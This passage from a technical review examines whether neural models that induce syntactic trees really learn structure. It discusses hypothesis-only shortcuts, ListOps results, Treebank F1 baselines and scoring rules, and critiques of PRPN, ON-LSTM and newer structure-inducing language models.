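Newer versions of these benchmarks were no safer from this shortcut. MMLU-Pro uses a language model to write extra wrong answers, and Chandak and colleagues think that machine-written choices make the problem worse. GoldenSwag's items were selected partly to resist the shortcut, and they do resist a model that is only prompted, but not one trained to look for patterns in the choices. HellaSwag was among the eleven tasks on which Wang, Tu and colleagues compared real trees with pause tokens, so a difference on HellaSwag may have little to do with how a model reads the question.

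But success without the question does not always mean the test is bad. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the choices, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some models used crude cues. One chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen, and it failed once the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. In other cases the written reasoning showed a model guessing the missing question and answering it. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence.

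Entailment data has improved in some places, though *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found cues to the label in hypotheses written by language models as well as in those written by people. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a Hebrew dataset on which the better of two hypothesis-only classifiers reached 42.4%, compared with 57.8% on an older Hebrew set and 33.3% by chance. The new dataset's contradictions are small edits of entailed hypotheses, so the two differ less in style.

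A low score from a model that sees only half of the input does not rule out shortcuts that need both halves. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with trivial patterns that appear only when the premise and hypothesis are combined. The Hebrew dataset could contain such a shortcut, since its neutral hypotheses come from a different document than the premise and may share fewer words with it.

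### Whether models use the cues

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful half-input baseline shows that a cue exists, "not that models use it". Finding out whether a model uses the cue requires testing that model. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took pairs that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the right label changed. A model trained on both sentences often changed its answer to match the new premise, even where the hypothesis contained a strong cue, whereas a model relying on that cue would have kept its old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in a prompt, and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

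An audit therefore justifies discounting a gain, because it shows that a model without hierarchical structure could have matched it. But it does not show that this model made its gain without such structure. Anywhere from none to all of the 70 answers by which ST-Gumbel led the LSTM on SNLI could be predictable from the hypothesis alone.

Scoring the gain separately on easy and hard items would narrow this down. In the MultiNLI results of Gururangan and colleagues, the newer model DIIN beat ESIM by 2.9 points overall, but by 4.8 points on the hard items and only 1.4 on the easy ones. Although the benchmark is full of cues in the hypothesis, most of that gain came from items those cues did not solve. The same split for a tree model could show that its gain did not come from the cues. It would not rule out word overlap, so the gain would also have to hold up on pairs like the doctor and the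 actor.

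## Artificial tasks built so that parsing is the natural way to succeed

Nobody knows in advance which items in a natural benchmark a model can answer without a tree. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the items with a program, so that each item has a known tree and its answer depends on that tree. Such a task also helps explain why the latent tree models learned poor trees. Either entailment did not reward good trees, or the models could not learn to parse. Nangia and Bowman built the ListOps dataset to test the second explanation.

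### Nested lists with one answer

A ListOps input is a list of digits with an operation in front, and any item in the list can be another list. The operations are MAX (the largest item), MIN (the smallest), MED (the median) and SM (the last digit of the sum). The answer is always a digit from 0 to 9, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The dataset has 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Models are trained only on the symbols and the answers, so they also have to learn what operations such as MAX do.

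In [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ], the inner list gives 4, and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9. A model that returns the largest digit anywhere in the input also answers 9, so a correct answer here doesn't show that the model parsed the input. In [MAX 2 1 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ], the inner list again gives 4, and the largest of 2, 1, 4 and 0 is 4, but the shortcut gives 7. To answer correctly, a model must treat the 7 as part of the MIN list.

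Other shortcuts sometimes work. The largest of five random digits is 9 about 41% of the time, so a model that uses only the outermost operation can score far above the 10% expected from random guessing on MAX lists. The most useful baseline is therefore the score of a good model without trees.

The correct tree combines each list from left to right, starting with its operation, and finishes an inner list before adding it to the outer one. A Tree-LSTM that follows this tree only has to store the state of one unfinished list at each node. An LSTM that reads from left to right must store the state of every open list, so it has to store more as nesting deepens. Nangia and Bowman found that deeper nesting lowered the scores of sequential models.

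The table shows their results. The best accuracy for each model comes from its best run or size, and the averages and self-F1 are over four runs.

| Model | Source of trees | Best accuracy | Average accuracy | F1 with true trees, best run | Self-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-LSTM | given the true trees | 98.7 | – | 100 | – |
| LSTM | none | 74.4 | 71.5 | – | – |
| RL-SPINN | learned from the answers | 64.8 | 60.7 | 71.1 | 30.8 |
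| ST-Gumbel | learned from the answers | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 32.3 |
| Random trees | chance | – | – | 24.2 | 30.1 |

Correct trees helped a great deal, unlike on entailment. The Tree-LSTM beat the LSTM by 24 points, and even a Tree-LSTM with 48-dimensional vectors reached 94.7%. Widening the LSTM from 128 to 1,024 dimensions raised its score only from 73.3% to 74.4%.

Both latent tree models did worse than the LSTM, which uses no trees. RL-SPINN's best run matched the true trees at an F1 of 71.1 but still scored about ten points below the LSTM. An expression of 40 symbols has 39 constituents, so at an F1 of 71 about 11 of them are wrong, and a merge that crosses the edge of a list can change the answer.

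That run was also unusually good. RL-SPINN's F1 with the true trees ranged from 18.5 to 71.1 across runs and averaged 39.8, slightly below the 41.6 a fixed left-branching rule would score. Separate runs of either model agreed with each other about as much as random trees do, so neither model had learned a consistent grammar. The latent tree models improved with training sets of up to 990,000 examples, but more slowly than the LSTM.

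The model with better trees did not always have better accuracy. With 48-dimensional vectors, ST-Gumbel's trees had an F1 of 55.3 and RL-SPINN's had 32.1, but RL-SPINN was more accurate, at 62.3% against 58.5%. A wrong tree can also give the right answer. In one expression, RL-SPINN merged three operations before it reached their digits, but this did not affect the answer because all three were sums.

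### Models that learned the trees

Nangia and Bowman suggested that the two models might be incapable of learning to parse. Havrylov and colleagues showed that training was a large part of the problem. They kept ST-Gumbel's parser design, trained it with reinforcement learning, and averaged 99.2% accuracy over five runs.

Two training changes mattered. One let the parser keep pace with the Tree-LSTM. The other compared the reward for each sampled tree with the reward for the tree the model would normally choose for the same expression. Without that comparison, the model would learn to avoid merges it had tried on long expressions, just because long expressions are harder. Either change alone left the average between 64% and 67%, so a low ListOps score does not prove that a design cannot represent the right trees.

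Havrylov and colleagues inferred from the accuracy that their model had found the correct way to parse. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Ordered Memory*, checked the trees directly. Their network reads from left to right and keeps a stack of memory slots, each holding the vector of a phrase or partial list. Before adding each new symbol, it chooses how much of the stack to merge into one phrase. The choice is a set of weights over the slots, so the network can learn it with ordinary gradients. Phrases outside the merge stay unchanged, whereas in earlier networks with weighted stacks the contents tended to blur together.

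To recover a tree, Shen and colleagues took the slot with the highest weight at each step. The network reached 99.97% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a transformer, and its trees had an F1 of 100 against the true ones, consistently across three runs. This is the clearest positive result for latent tree learning, since the model recovered the whole grammar from the answers alone.

Accuracy depended on the function for combining two vectors as well as on the tree. Shen and colleagues had designed a new function, and replacing it with a simpler one lowered accuracy to 63.1%.

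Accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe (2023), in *NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge Ordered Memory Baselines*, reproduced the result with 99.93% accuracy when they trained on the full training set. The same network scored 61.15% when trained on only 20,000 examples. They did not score its trees, so the drop could come from bad trees, bad composition or both.

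### Longer, deeper and wider inputs

A model could do well on expressions like those in its training data without learning a general rule, but one that has learned how nested lists work should also handle longer or more deeply nested lists. Havrylov and colleagues' model, trained on expressions of up to 130 symbols, lost little accuracy on expressions of up to 1,000.

*Beam Tree Recursive Cells* compares several models on such tests. Its model scores neighbouring pairs as ST-Gumbel does, but keeps up to five partial trees at a time, so it can recover from an early mistake. All the models trained on expressions of at most 100 symbols, with at most five items in each list, and combined vectors with the same function, which Shen and colleagues had introduced. The table gives the median accuracy of three runs. The last two columns are for expressions of 100 to 1,000 symbols with 10 or 15 items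 in each list.

| Source of trees | Ordinary test | 900–1,000 symbols | 10 items | 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trees | 99.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| Ordered Memory | 99.9 | 76.9 | 84.2 | 75.1 |
| Beam tree model | 99.9 | 97.2 | 76.1 | 67.9 |
| ST-Gumbel design | 74.9 | 37.9 | 51.4 | 50.5 |
| Random trees | 70.6 | 37.5 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
| Balanced trees | 59.4 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| Left to right, no tree learning | 84.1 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 30.1 |

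The left-to-right network scored 84.1% on the ordinary test, so a score in the eighties does not require correct trees. On the longest expressions, its accuracy fell almost to chance. ST-Gumbel did no better than random trees on those expressions, which suggests that its learned trees contributed very little. Three models that tied on the ordinary test scored differently on expressions ten times longer.

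Ordered Memory was also unstable. Over ten runs trained on expressions with at most six levels of nesting, it averaged 61.9% on the longest expressions, with a standard deviation of 29 points, while a simpler version of the beam tree model averaged 97.9%. An F1 of 100 on the ordinary test did not guarantee that the network would handle much longer expressions. A small increase in depth is an easier test than a large increase in length. After training on at most six levels of nesting, a transformer variant designed for such tasks scored 96.7% in its best run on expressions with 8 to 10 levels, but only 22.1% on expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols.

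Even the network given the true trees lost about 20 points when lists had more items. The trees were still correct, so the weakness must lie in how the network combines the items. On lists of ten, Ordered Memory averaged 83.2% and this network 81.2%, which *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* takes as a sign that Ordered Memory's success is not just a matter of better parsing. The difference may be noise, though, since the standard deviations were 2.4 and 2.8 points.

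Later models have closed part of the gap. *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (2023) introduced a more efficient beam tree model that beat most earlier ones. *Recursion in Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) reports that this model reached 99.5% accuracy on the longest expressions and 83.0% on lists of ten.

The version of the task matters when comparing results. Long Range Arena, a widely used set of long-input tests, includes a ListOps version with expressions of up to about 2,000 symbols. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea report that a network with balanced trees scored 55.2% after training on this version, close to the 59% to 63% that designs made for long inputs scored. Ordered Memory reached 80.1% on the same test set after training only on short expressions. A modest lead among models trained on the long version is therefore weak evidence that one of them parses better.

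Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, found that balanced trees did even better on shallow expressions. They trained their models on expressions of up to 40 symbols with at most three levels of nesting. On expressions of up to 80 symbols, a network with balanced trees averaged 84.1%, compared with 65.9% for an LSTM and 68.2% for the best transformer. A balanced tree ignores the brackets, so its structure is wrong for most expressions. When Pert and colleagues increased the nesting to five levels, allowed 14 items per list and tested on 101 to 200 symbols, the balanced network scored 41.4%.

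Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, report 100% accuracy on ListOps from a small transformer trained on shallow expressions. The transformer applies one layer repeatedly and keeps a running count that rises at each opening bracket and falls at each closing one, so the highest count marks the most deeply nested lists. Each pass of the layer replaces those lists with their values. For [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ], the first pass turns the inner list into 4 and the second returns 9. The network learns which symbols change the count and how to evaluate a list, but its designers supplied the procedure for finding the nesting. Its perfect score is therefore good evidence that it computes hierarchically, but weaker evidence that it discovered the hierarchy.

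### Whether accuracy and correct trees rise together

Ordered Memory had both near-perfect accuracy and perfect trees. At lower accuracies, accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the trees are correct, as the two latent tree models of 2018 show. Most later studies compare only accuracy, so there is little evidence about how closely it is related to tree correctness at levels between those of the 2018 models and Ordered Memory.

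Even near-perfect accuracy may not show which tree a model has built. Shen and colleagues also tested Ordered Memory on a logical inference task, in which a model decides how two formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" relate to each other. After training on formulas with at most six operations, Ordered Memory scored 98% on formulas with seven and 92% on formulas with twelve, while an LSTM fell from 88% to 69%. But the F1 of Ordered Memory's trees averaged 84.3, with a standard deviation of 14.4 across five runs. When Shen and colleagues inspected the trees, they found that the network had grouped consecutive operations differently in different runs, and that all of these groupings led to the correct result. The lower F1 here therefore does not mean that the network had failed to learn the structure.

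Another way to check the computation is to ask for the value of every operation. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) does this with a transformer that can fill in blanks in any order. For the expression SUMMOD (MAX (MIN (2, 5), 7), MIN (3, 8)), the model has to produce 2, 7, 3 and 0, the values of MIN (2, 5), the MAX operation, MIN (3, 8) and the whole expression. The model gets credit only if all the values are right, so guessing the final answer is not enough. It trained on expressions with up to five levels of nesting, and it generalised worse to deeper ones when training favoured filling in the blanks it was most confident about first.

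### From nested lists to English

Success on ListOps shows that a model can induce structure when the task rewards it, but not that it will do so on natural language. The model of Havrylov and colleagues provides the most direct comparison, because the same design solved ListOps but produced nearly trivial trees when trained on entailment and sentiment. On those tasks, its parser spread its probability over many different trees, which Havrylov and colleagues interpret as having no preference for any particular grammar.

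The other successful models gained little on natural language from their parsing ability. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* reports that Ordered Memory scored 72.5% on MultiNLI, only 0.3 points above the network with random trees. After training on MultiNLI, a beam tree model that had scored 99.4% on ListOps produced several weighted parses of "i shot an elephant in my pajamas". The tree with the most weight, 40%, contained the groups "shot an" and "elephant in". The other trees had more weight in total and kept "an elephant" together. These trees are only a rough guide to what the network computes, since the function that combines the vectors can compensate for a bad grouping.

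ListOps is also easier to parse than English in that its brackets mark where every list begins and ends. A model can find the nesting by counting brackets, as Ito and colleagues' network does. English sentences have no such marks, and a reader often has to use the meaning of the words to decide what a phrase like "with the telescope" modifies.

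## Comparing induced trees with linguists' trees and with each other

Unlike ListOps expressions, English sentences do not come with correct trees, so researchers usually score a model's trees against the Penn Treebank. The meaning of a given F1 score depends on the baselines and the scoring rules.

### Baselines and scoring rules

English sentences often start with a short subject, followed by a verb and everything that depends on it. Many phrases therefore run to the end of the sentence, as in a right-branching tree. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores of trivial trees on the Treebank's test sentences: 39.5 for right-branching trees and 8.7 for left-branching ones. Binary trees can average at most 84.3, because many of the Treebank's groups are flat. A model that scores 50 is therefore only about a quarter of the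 way from the right-branching score to the maximum.

These baselines vary by language. Right-branching trees score 20.0 on Chinese and 9.8 on Japanese, where left-branching trees score 29.4. A model that favors right-branching trees for reasons unrelated to syntax will therefore score higher on English and lower on Japanese.

Punctuation can affect F1 more than the choice of model does. If the whole-sentence span is not counted, the right-branching tree for "the old man slept late" has an F1 of 33 without the full stop. With the full stop, the right-branching tree groups "late ." first, then "slept late .", so every phrase it builds contains the full stop. In the reference tree, only the whole sentence does, so F1 falls to 0. *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2018) reports an F1 of only 16.5 for right-branching trees on full test sentences, which include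 punctuation.

Most later work follows the evaluation rules that *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020) describes. Researchers remove punctuation, ignore constituents that every tree contains, compute F1 for each sentence and average the scores. *Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* (2021) defends removing punctuation by arguing that treating commas consistently matters more than matching the Treebank's guideline for them. *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021) removes only sentence-final punctuation, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

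Researchers have also used linguists' trees to choose between versions of "unsupervised" models, often by F1 on 1,700 labelled Treebank sentences. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, trained an ordinary supervised parser on those sentences instead. It beat all the unsupervised parsers they compared, even with only 50 sentences for training and five for tuning. An unsupervised model chosen by its F1 on labelled sentences was not trained on correct trees, but part of its F1 may come from the selection.

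### Learning from text instead of answers

The trees from latent tree models trained on entailment labels had matched the Treebank's no better than random trees did. The Parsing-Reading-Predict Network, or PRPN, instead learns by predicting the next word. For the gap before each word, a small network uses that word and a few earlier ones to estimate a "syntactic distance", which is large where a phrase boundary is likely. These distances control which earlier words the model can use for its prediction, so the prediction error also trains the small network. Splitting the sentence at the largest distance, and then splitting each part in the same way, gives a tree.

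The first paper on PRPN reported strong parsing scores, but for a model tuned, and even trained, on what was effectively the test set. Htut and colleagues reran the public code with separate test data and five random starts. The table gives average F1 for two sizes of PRPN, on Treebank sentences of up to ten words without punctuation and on the full test set.

| Trees | Learned from | Up to 10 words | Full test set |
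|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 34.7 | 21.3 |
| Left-branching | – | 28.7 | 13.1 |
| Right-branching | – | 61.7 | 16.5 |
| RL-SPINN | entailment labels | – | 13.2 |
| ST-Gumbel | entailment labels | – | 19.0 |
| PRPN, small | predicting the entailment sentences | 66.3 | 38.3 |
| PRPN, large | predicting news text | 70.5 | 37.4 |

The original result held up, and PRPN did far better than the models trained on task labels. The small PRPN and ST-Gumbel learned from the same entailment sentences, but PRPN was trained to predict their words and ST-Gumbel to predict their labels. PRPN's F1 was twice as high. The two designs also differ, so the training signal may not explain the whole gap. Still, the sentences clearly contained information about phrases that ST-Gumbel did not learn from the labels.

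PRPN's trees were more accurate near the top than near the bottom. It correctly grouped "The entire Minoan civilization" as a phrase, but one version wrongly grouped "The entire Minoan" within it. The ranking also depended on sentence length. When trained on the entailment sentences, the large PRPN averaged 52.4 on short sentences, well below the right-branching rule, but its best run scored 42.8 on the full test set, the highest of all.

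Scores have risen a good deal since then. In the comparison by Yamaki and colleagues, the first neural grammar model, from 2019, scores 50.8, and their own model scores 64.6 when it learns from text alone. The comparison also lists PRPN at 37.4, two points below right-branching trees. Htut and colleagues obtained the same average for PRPN in a test where right-branching trees scored 16.5, so PRPN and right-branching trees were probably scored under different rules in the comparison. In *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, which strips punctuation, PRPN's best run scores 47.9.

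### A search procedure that leans right

Ordered Neurons, or ON-LSTM, is an LSTM that ranks its memory cells. Whenever it erases a cell, it also erases all lower-ranked cells, so information about long phrases tends to collect in the high-ranked cells. The amount it erases at a word serves as the height of the phrase boundary before that word. The model scored 47.7 on the Treebank test set, and researchers took this as a sign that its ranked memory had captured syntax.

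Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, tried the same method on an ordinary LSTM with the same number of parameters. They added up its forget gates at each word to measure how much it forgot, and built trees from those numbers. The LSTM scored 47.0.

They then examined the search procedure that turns such numbers into trees. It finds the word with the highest score, cuts the sentence before that word, and repeats this within each part. If the highest-scoring word is already the first in its part, the search splits it off alone. Suppose the right tree is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). To separate "some trees" from the rest, "grow" must have the highest score. But "grow" then also has the highest score in "grow branches leftwards", so the next cut splits it off and gives (grow (branches leftwards)). No set of scores can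 produce the correct tree. Because of this restriction, the search can build 13 of the 14 binary trees for five words and 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten words.

The search also leans right. With random scores, it is twice as likely to group the last few words of a sentence into a constituent as the same number of words at the start. Dyer and colleagues estimated that random scores earn an F1 of 19.9 with this search, compared with 18.3 for trees drawn evenly from all binary trees and 16.8 for a mirrored search that leans left. The lean alone therefore adds less than two points when the scores contain no information. When they used the mirrored search on the trained LSTM, F1 fell from 47.0 to 33.8. Some of that drop must have another cause, since the mirrored search also puts the high-scoring word at the end of the old phrase rather than the start of the new one. Their result doesn't show how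 much of the 47.0 comes from the LSTM and how much from the search.

*Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons* reran ON-LSTM five times and found an average F1 of 46.4. The runs agreed with each other far more than random trees did, whose self-F1 was 24.8. They also made the same kind of mistake, such as cutting "before prices stabilize" before the verb and so grouping "before prices". Across 30 sampled subordinate clauses, each run made its highest cut before the verb in 67% to 90% of cases, which the Treebank's trees never do. The paper suggests that a model reading from left to right cannot predict at "after" whether a clause or a phrase such as "after 2 hours" will follow, whereas a verb almost always starts a large phrase. The model also did worse than random splitting on some groups inside long noun phrases, such as "Secretary of State" in "Secretary of State James Baker".

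### Trees learned through translation

Translation combines a downstream task with text prediction, because the model generates each sentence word by word. Htut, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Inducing Constituency Trees through Neural Machine Translation*, used PRPN and ON-LSTM as the part of a translation system that generates the English output. They trained each system five times and scored the trees it produced for the reference translations against the Stanford Parser's trees. The table gives medians for German–English systems that work with whole words, with standard deviations in brackets. The F1 for ON-LSTM is from its best layer.

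| Model | BLEU | F1, trained to translate | F1, trained only to predict text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 26.1 (0.3) | – | – |
| PRPN | 29.6 (0.5) | 53.0 (15.2) | 44.6 (3.0) |
| ON-LSTM | 28.3 (0.9) | 42.4 (13.5) | 38.1 (1.3) |

Taken alone, the medians are good evidence of learned structure, since both tree models translated better than the LSTM and produced better trees than the same models trained only to predict text. But translation scores hardly changed between runs, while tree scores varied widely. PRPN's best run had an F1 of 56.1, its median was 53.0 and its standard deviation was 15.2, so at least one run must have scored below 28. That run must have translated about as well as the others. Htut and colleagues concluded that translation quality is a poor guide to tree quality, and that a translation model can do well without using its latent trees.

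The variation was smaller in some settings. When PRPN generated subwords instead of whole words, its F1 had a standard deviation of only 2.4. Its BLEU in that setting was 31.0, compared with 30.7 for the LSTM, so the more consistent trees came with almost no gain. For ON-LSTM, even which layer had the best trees varied from run to run.

### Three newer models, three runs each

In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) compared three designs that build trees while learning to predict text. StructFormer and UDGN (Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network) predict hidden words. Each contains a parser that links every word to a "head" (a subject's head is its verb, for example), and these links limit which words can influence each other. GPST (Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer) builds a binary constituent tree and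 generates the sentence through shift and reduce actions. For English, they trained three models of each design, each with about 15 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens.

Agreement between two runs of StructFormer or UDGN, measured as the percentage of words with the same head, fell in a similar range for both models, around 15 points. GPST's runs also varied, though its F1 scores are on a different scale. Each run settled on its own trees. After 50,000 steps, trees from consecutive checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, were at least 87% similar by the measure used for each design, so the runs did not differ simply because training stopped too early.

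Trivial rules explain some of the trees but not all. In the three StructFormer runs, 80% to 86% of words had an adjacent word as their head. The head was more often the previous word in the first run (48% against 32%) and the next word in the third (51% against 32%). GPST's F1 against left-branching trees was 16.4, 29.9 and 39.8 in its three runs. Arps and colleagues judged that none of the English models had collapsed to a trivial tree, but these runs differed in the direction their trees leaned, despite training on the same text.

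Arps and colleagues compared the best run of each structured design with a plain transformer on BLiMP, which tests grammar with minimal pairs, and the structured models did not do better.

| Model | BLiMP, all | Subject–verb agreement | Ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 76.3 | 85.6 | 80.7 |
| StructFormer | 73.5 | 84.2 | 75.8 |
| UDGN | 69.8 | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| GPST | 72.4 | 87.6 | 59.2 |

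GPST beat the transformer in four of the twelve areas of grammar, including agreement, but scored 21 points lower on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in.

Arps and colleagues also trained the models on artificial bracket languages, where every string has a known structure and "( [ ] )" is correct but "( [ ) ]" is not. One language includes brackets that can close more than one type, just as "fish" can be singular or plural. On strings as long as those in training, every model distinguished correct strings from altered ones almost perfectly. On strings up to twice as long, GPST did best, and its performance fell the least when the altered brackets were far apart. UDGN beat the transformer by 8.8 points on one kind of alteration, while StructFormer beat the transformer only slightly.

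GPST's trees were also accurate, containing about 88% of the true constituents with 64 types of bracket, and its runs agreed with each other in every bracket language. This is fair evidence that structure helped where the grammar was simple and known. But Arps and colleagues had no compute-matched control, and GPST took almost four times as long per training step as the transformer on these strings. One of GPST's training objectives also favours balanced trees, which could account for some of the agreement between runs.

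For the other two designs, StructFormer and UDGN, accuracy revealed little about the trees. In the language with ambiguous brackets, StructFormer linked at most 8% of brackets to their true partners and still scored close to 100% on strings of familiar length. Of the three UDGN runs on that language, two agreed with each other on 82% of links but each matched only about half of the true ones, while the third matched 78%. Runs of the same design never differed by more than three points in accuracy.

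### Better prediction without better trees

Whether better text prediction went with better trees in PRPN depended on the comparison. Htut and colleagues stopped training the large version either at its best text prediction or at its best parsing score. Stopping at its best text prediction gave both lower perplexity (61.4 against 81.6) and higher F1 (37.4 against 33.4). But the small version trained on entailment sentences had an F1 of 38.3 with a perplexity of about 800 on news text. That perplexity is hard to compare with the others because the model had a larger vocabulary and different training text, though it could parse news despite predicting it poorly.

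The clearest evidence comes from grammar models, which have no downstream task. A probabilistic context-free grammar is a list of rules, such as "A becomes B followed by C", each with a probability. The probability of a sentence *x* is the sum over all its possible trees *t*:

*P*(*x*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> *P*(*x*, *t*)

Training adjusts the grammar's rules to make the sentences in a large text as probable as possible. A sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible trees, so different trees can produce the same total. For example, one grammar can put all the probability of "the old man" on (the (old man)) and another can put the same amount on ((the old) man), and both predict the phrase equally well. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) argues that training has many such equally good solutions, which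 prefer different trees, and that this is why repeated runs vary so much.

Yamaki and colleagues found this with real text. They compared their model with an earlier one, SN-PCFG, and trained each five times.

| Language | Log-likelihood, new model | Log-likelihood, SN-PCFG | F1, new model | F1, SN-PCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −108.4 | −105.8 | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| Chinese | −130.0 | −129.9 | 51.8 | 40.6 |
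| French | −131.5 | −130.8 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| German | −84.6 | −83.2 | 49.0 | 49.4 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means better prediction. SN-PCFG predicted the English sentences better than the other model but parsed them less accurately. In Chinese the two models predicted almost equally well, but their F1 scores differed by 11 points. Yamaki and colleagues attribute the difference to the models having learned different grammars during training.

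Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, replaced most of the training signal. They asked a large language model to paraphrase each sentence many times, on the idea that a real phrase such as "until late night" is more likely to survive a paraphrase whole than a random string of words. They then rewarded trees whose constituents had survived. The score of a tree is proportional to

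Σ<sub>s in t</sub> *F*(*s*) × log(*N* / *N*<sub>s</sub>)

where *s* is a constituent, *F*(*s*) is how often it appears in the paraphrases as the longest shared string, *N* is the number of sentences in the corpus, and *N*<sub>s</sub> is how many of them share it in the same way. The logarithm gives less weight to strings that turn up everywhere.

With this objective, F1 rose by an average of 7.85 points across five grammar models and four languages, and SN-PCFG's English score rose from 58.2 to 67.2. The gain came from a signal that plain text prediction had not supplied, since the paraphrases bring in whatever the large language model has learned about phrases. Chen and colleagues kept the likelihood in their objective because it made training more stable. They found that likelihood correlates strongly with parsing accuracy early in training but only weakly overall. Better prediction may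 therefore help distinguish a poor grammar from a reasonable one, but it only weakly indicates which of two reasonable grammars has the better trees.

In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) studied a model whose small task gains came with trees unlike those linguists draw. The Tree Transformer lets each word attend only to words in its own constituent, and the constituents grow from layer to layer. Ginn trained one the size of BERT on 51 million tokens and had it parse thousands of simple sentences. In sentences such as "the dogs run", it grouped "the" with the noun first 93% of the time, as most linguists would. But when an adjective came before the noun, it grouped "the big" before "big dog" 82% of the time. Both results are consistent with a tendency to join the first two words of a sentence, which ST-Gumbel also had. Ginn's model kept a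 relative clause together as one constituent only about 5% of the time.

When neither model was pretrained, the same design beat an ordinary transformer by 0.7 points at detecting agreement errors, a statistically significant difference over ten trials. On a harder test with deeply nested clauses, the pretrained Tree Transformer scored 57.4 and the pretrained BERT 54.6, although BERT had been trained on far more text. On a test of intermediate difficulty, an untrained BERT did better than either version of the Tree Transformer. Ginn suggests that the small gains may come from adding any structure to the data, even random structure.

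### When linguists disagree

The defence that a low-scoring model follows a different grammar has some basis, because linguists disagree about details and the reference trees contain errors. For example, the Stanford Parser grouped "neutral tree" in "a climate neutral tree", while Htut and colleagues' PRPN correctly grouped "climate neutral". Scores can also depend on how flat groups are converted into binary ones. GPST's trees matched a parser's trees 2.6 to 2.7 points better when Arps and colleagues turned flat groups into left-leaning ones, such as ((the old) man), than into right-leaning ones.

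Such disagreements can explain a difference of a few points, but not the gap between ST-Gumbel's score of 19 and the 54 scored by the models that had learned from a conventional parser. Ginn draws "the dogs run" under several theories, and most of the trees, though different, join "the" to "dogs" before adding "run". A model that regularly breaks up relative clauses conflicts with nearly all of these theories. ON-LSTM cuts before the verb as consistently as a rival grammar should, but it produces groups such as "before prices", which cannot stand alone or be replaced by a single word.

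*Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2023) found that unsupervised parsers differ in which types of phrase they recover and in how well they parse long sentences. If they had all learned the same grammar, and it was better than the Treebank's, their parses should differ from the Treebank's in more similar ways.

High agreement with the Treebank is stronger evidence than low agreement, as long as the score beats right-branching trees under the same rules, holds across runs and does not depend on tuning with labelled trees. Under those conditions, it shows that the model's states contain information about phrases that did not come from labelled trees, but not that the model uses the trees to predict words or answer questions. In the experiment by Dyer and colleagues, the search built its trees from the LSTM's forget gates after the LSTM had finished reading, so the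 LSTM never had access to them. Its predictions would have been the same if the search had favoured the opposite branching direction.

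## Cases where apparent structure was traced to simpler cues

A parser whose F1 is well above that of trivial trees is not just following a fixed rule that ignores the words, but it may still be using only one fact about them, such as whether a word names a visible object. In each of the following cases, a model's designers reported that it had discovered structure by itself, and other experiments simplified the model, removed parts of it or compared it with a hand-written rule. Only the parser trained on captions deals with phrases inside a sentence. The other models group characters into words or sentences into documents, but the inference from scores to structure is the same.

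### A parser trained on pictures and captions

In *Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition*, Shi, Mao and colleagues (2019) trained a parser on 82,783 photographs with five captions each, without any parse trees. They reasoned that real phrases should match pictures better than arbitrary strings of words do, so the match could teach a parser where the phrases are. Their model, the Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Learner (VG-NSL), repeatedly merges the best-scoring pair of adjacent words or phrases, as ST-Gumbel does. During training, the parser gets a reward after each merge equal to the new phrase's "concreteness", which measures how much better the phrase matches its own picture than it matches other pictures, and how much better it matches that picture than phrases from other captions do. Once trained, the parser needs only the text.

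Some versions also have a head-initial bias, which reduces the reward for joining an abstract phrase to whatever comes before it. In "a white cat on the lawn", this favors joining "on" with "the lawn" rather than with "a white cat".

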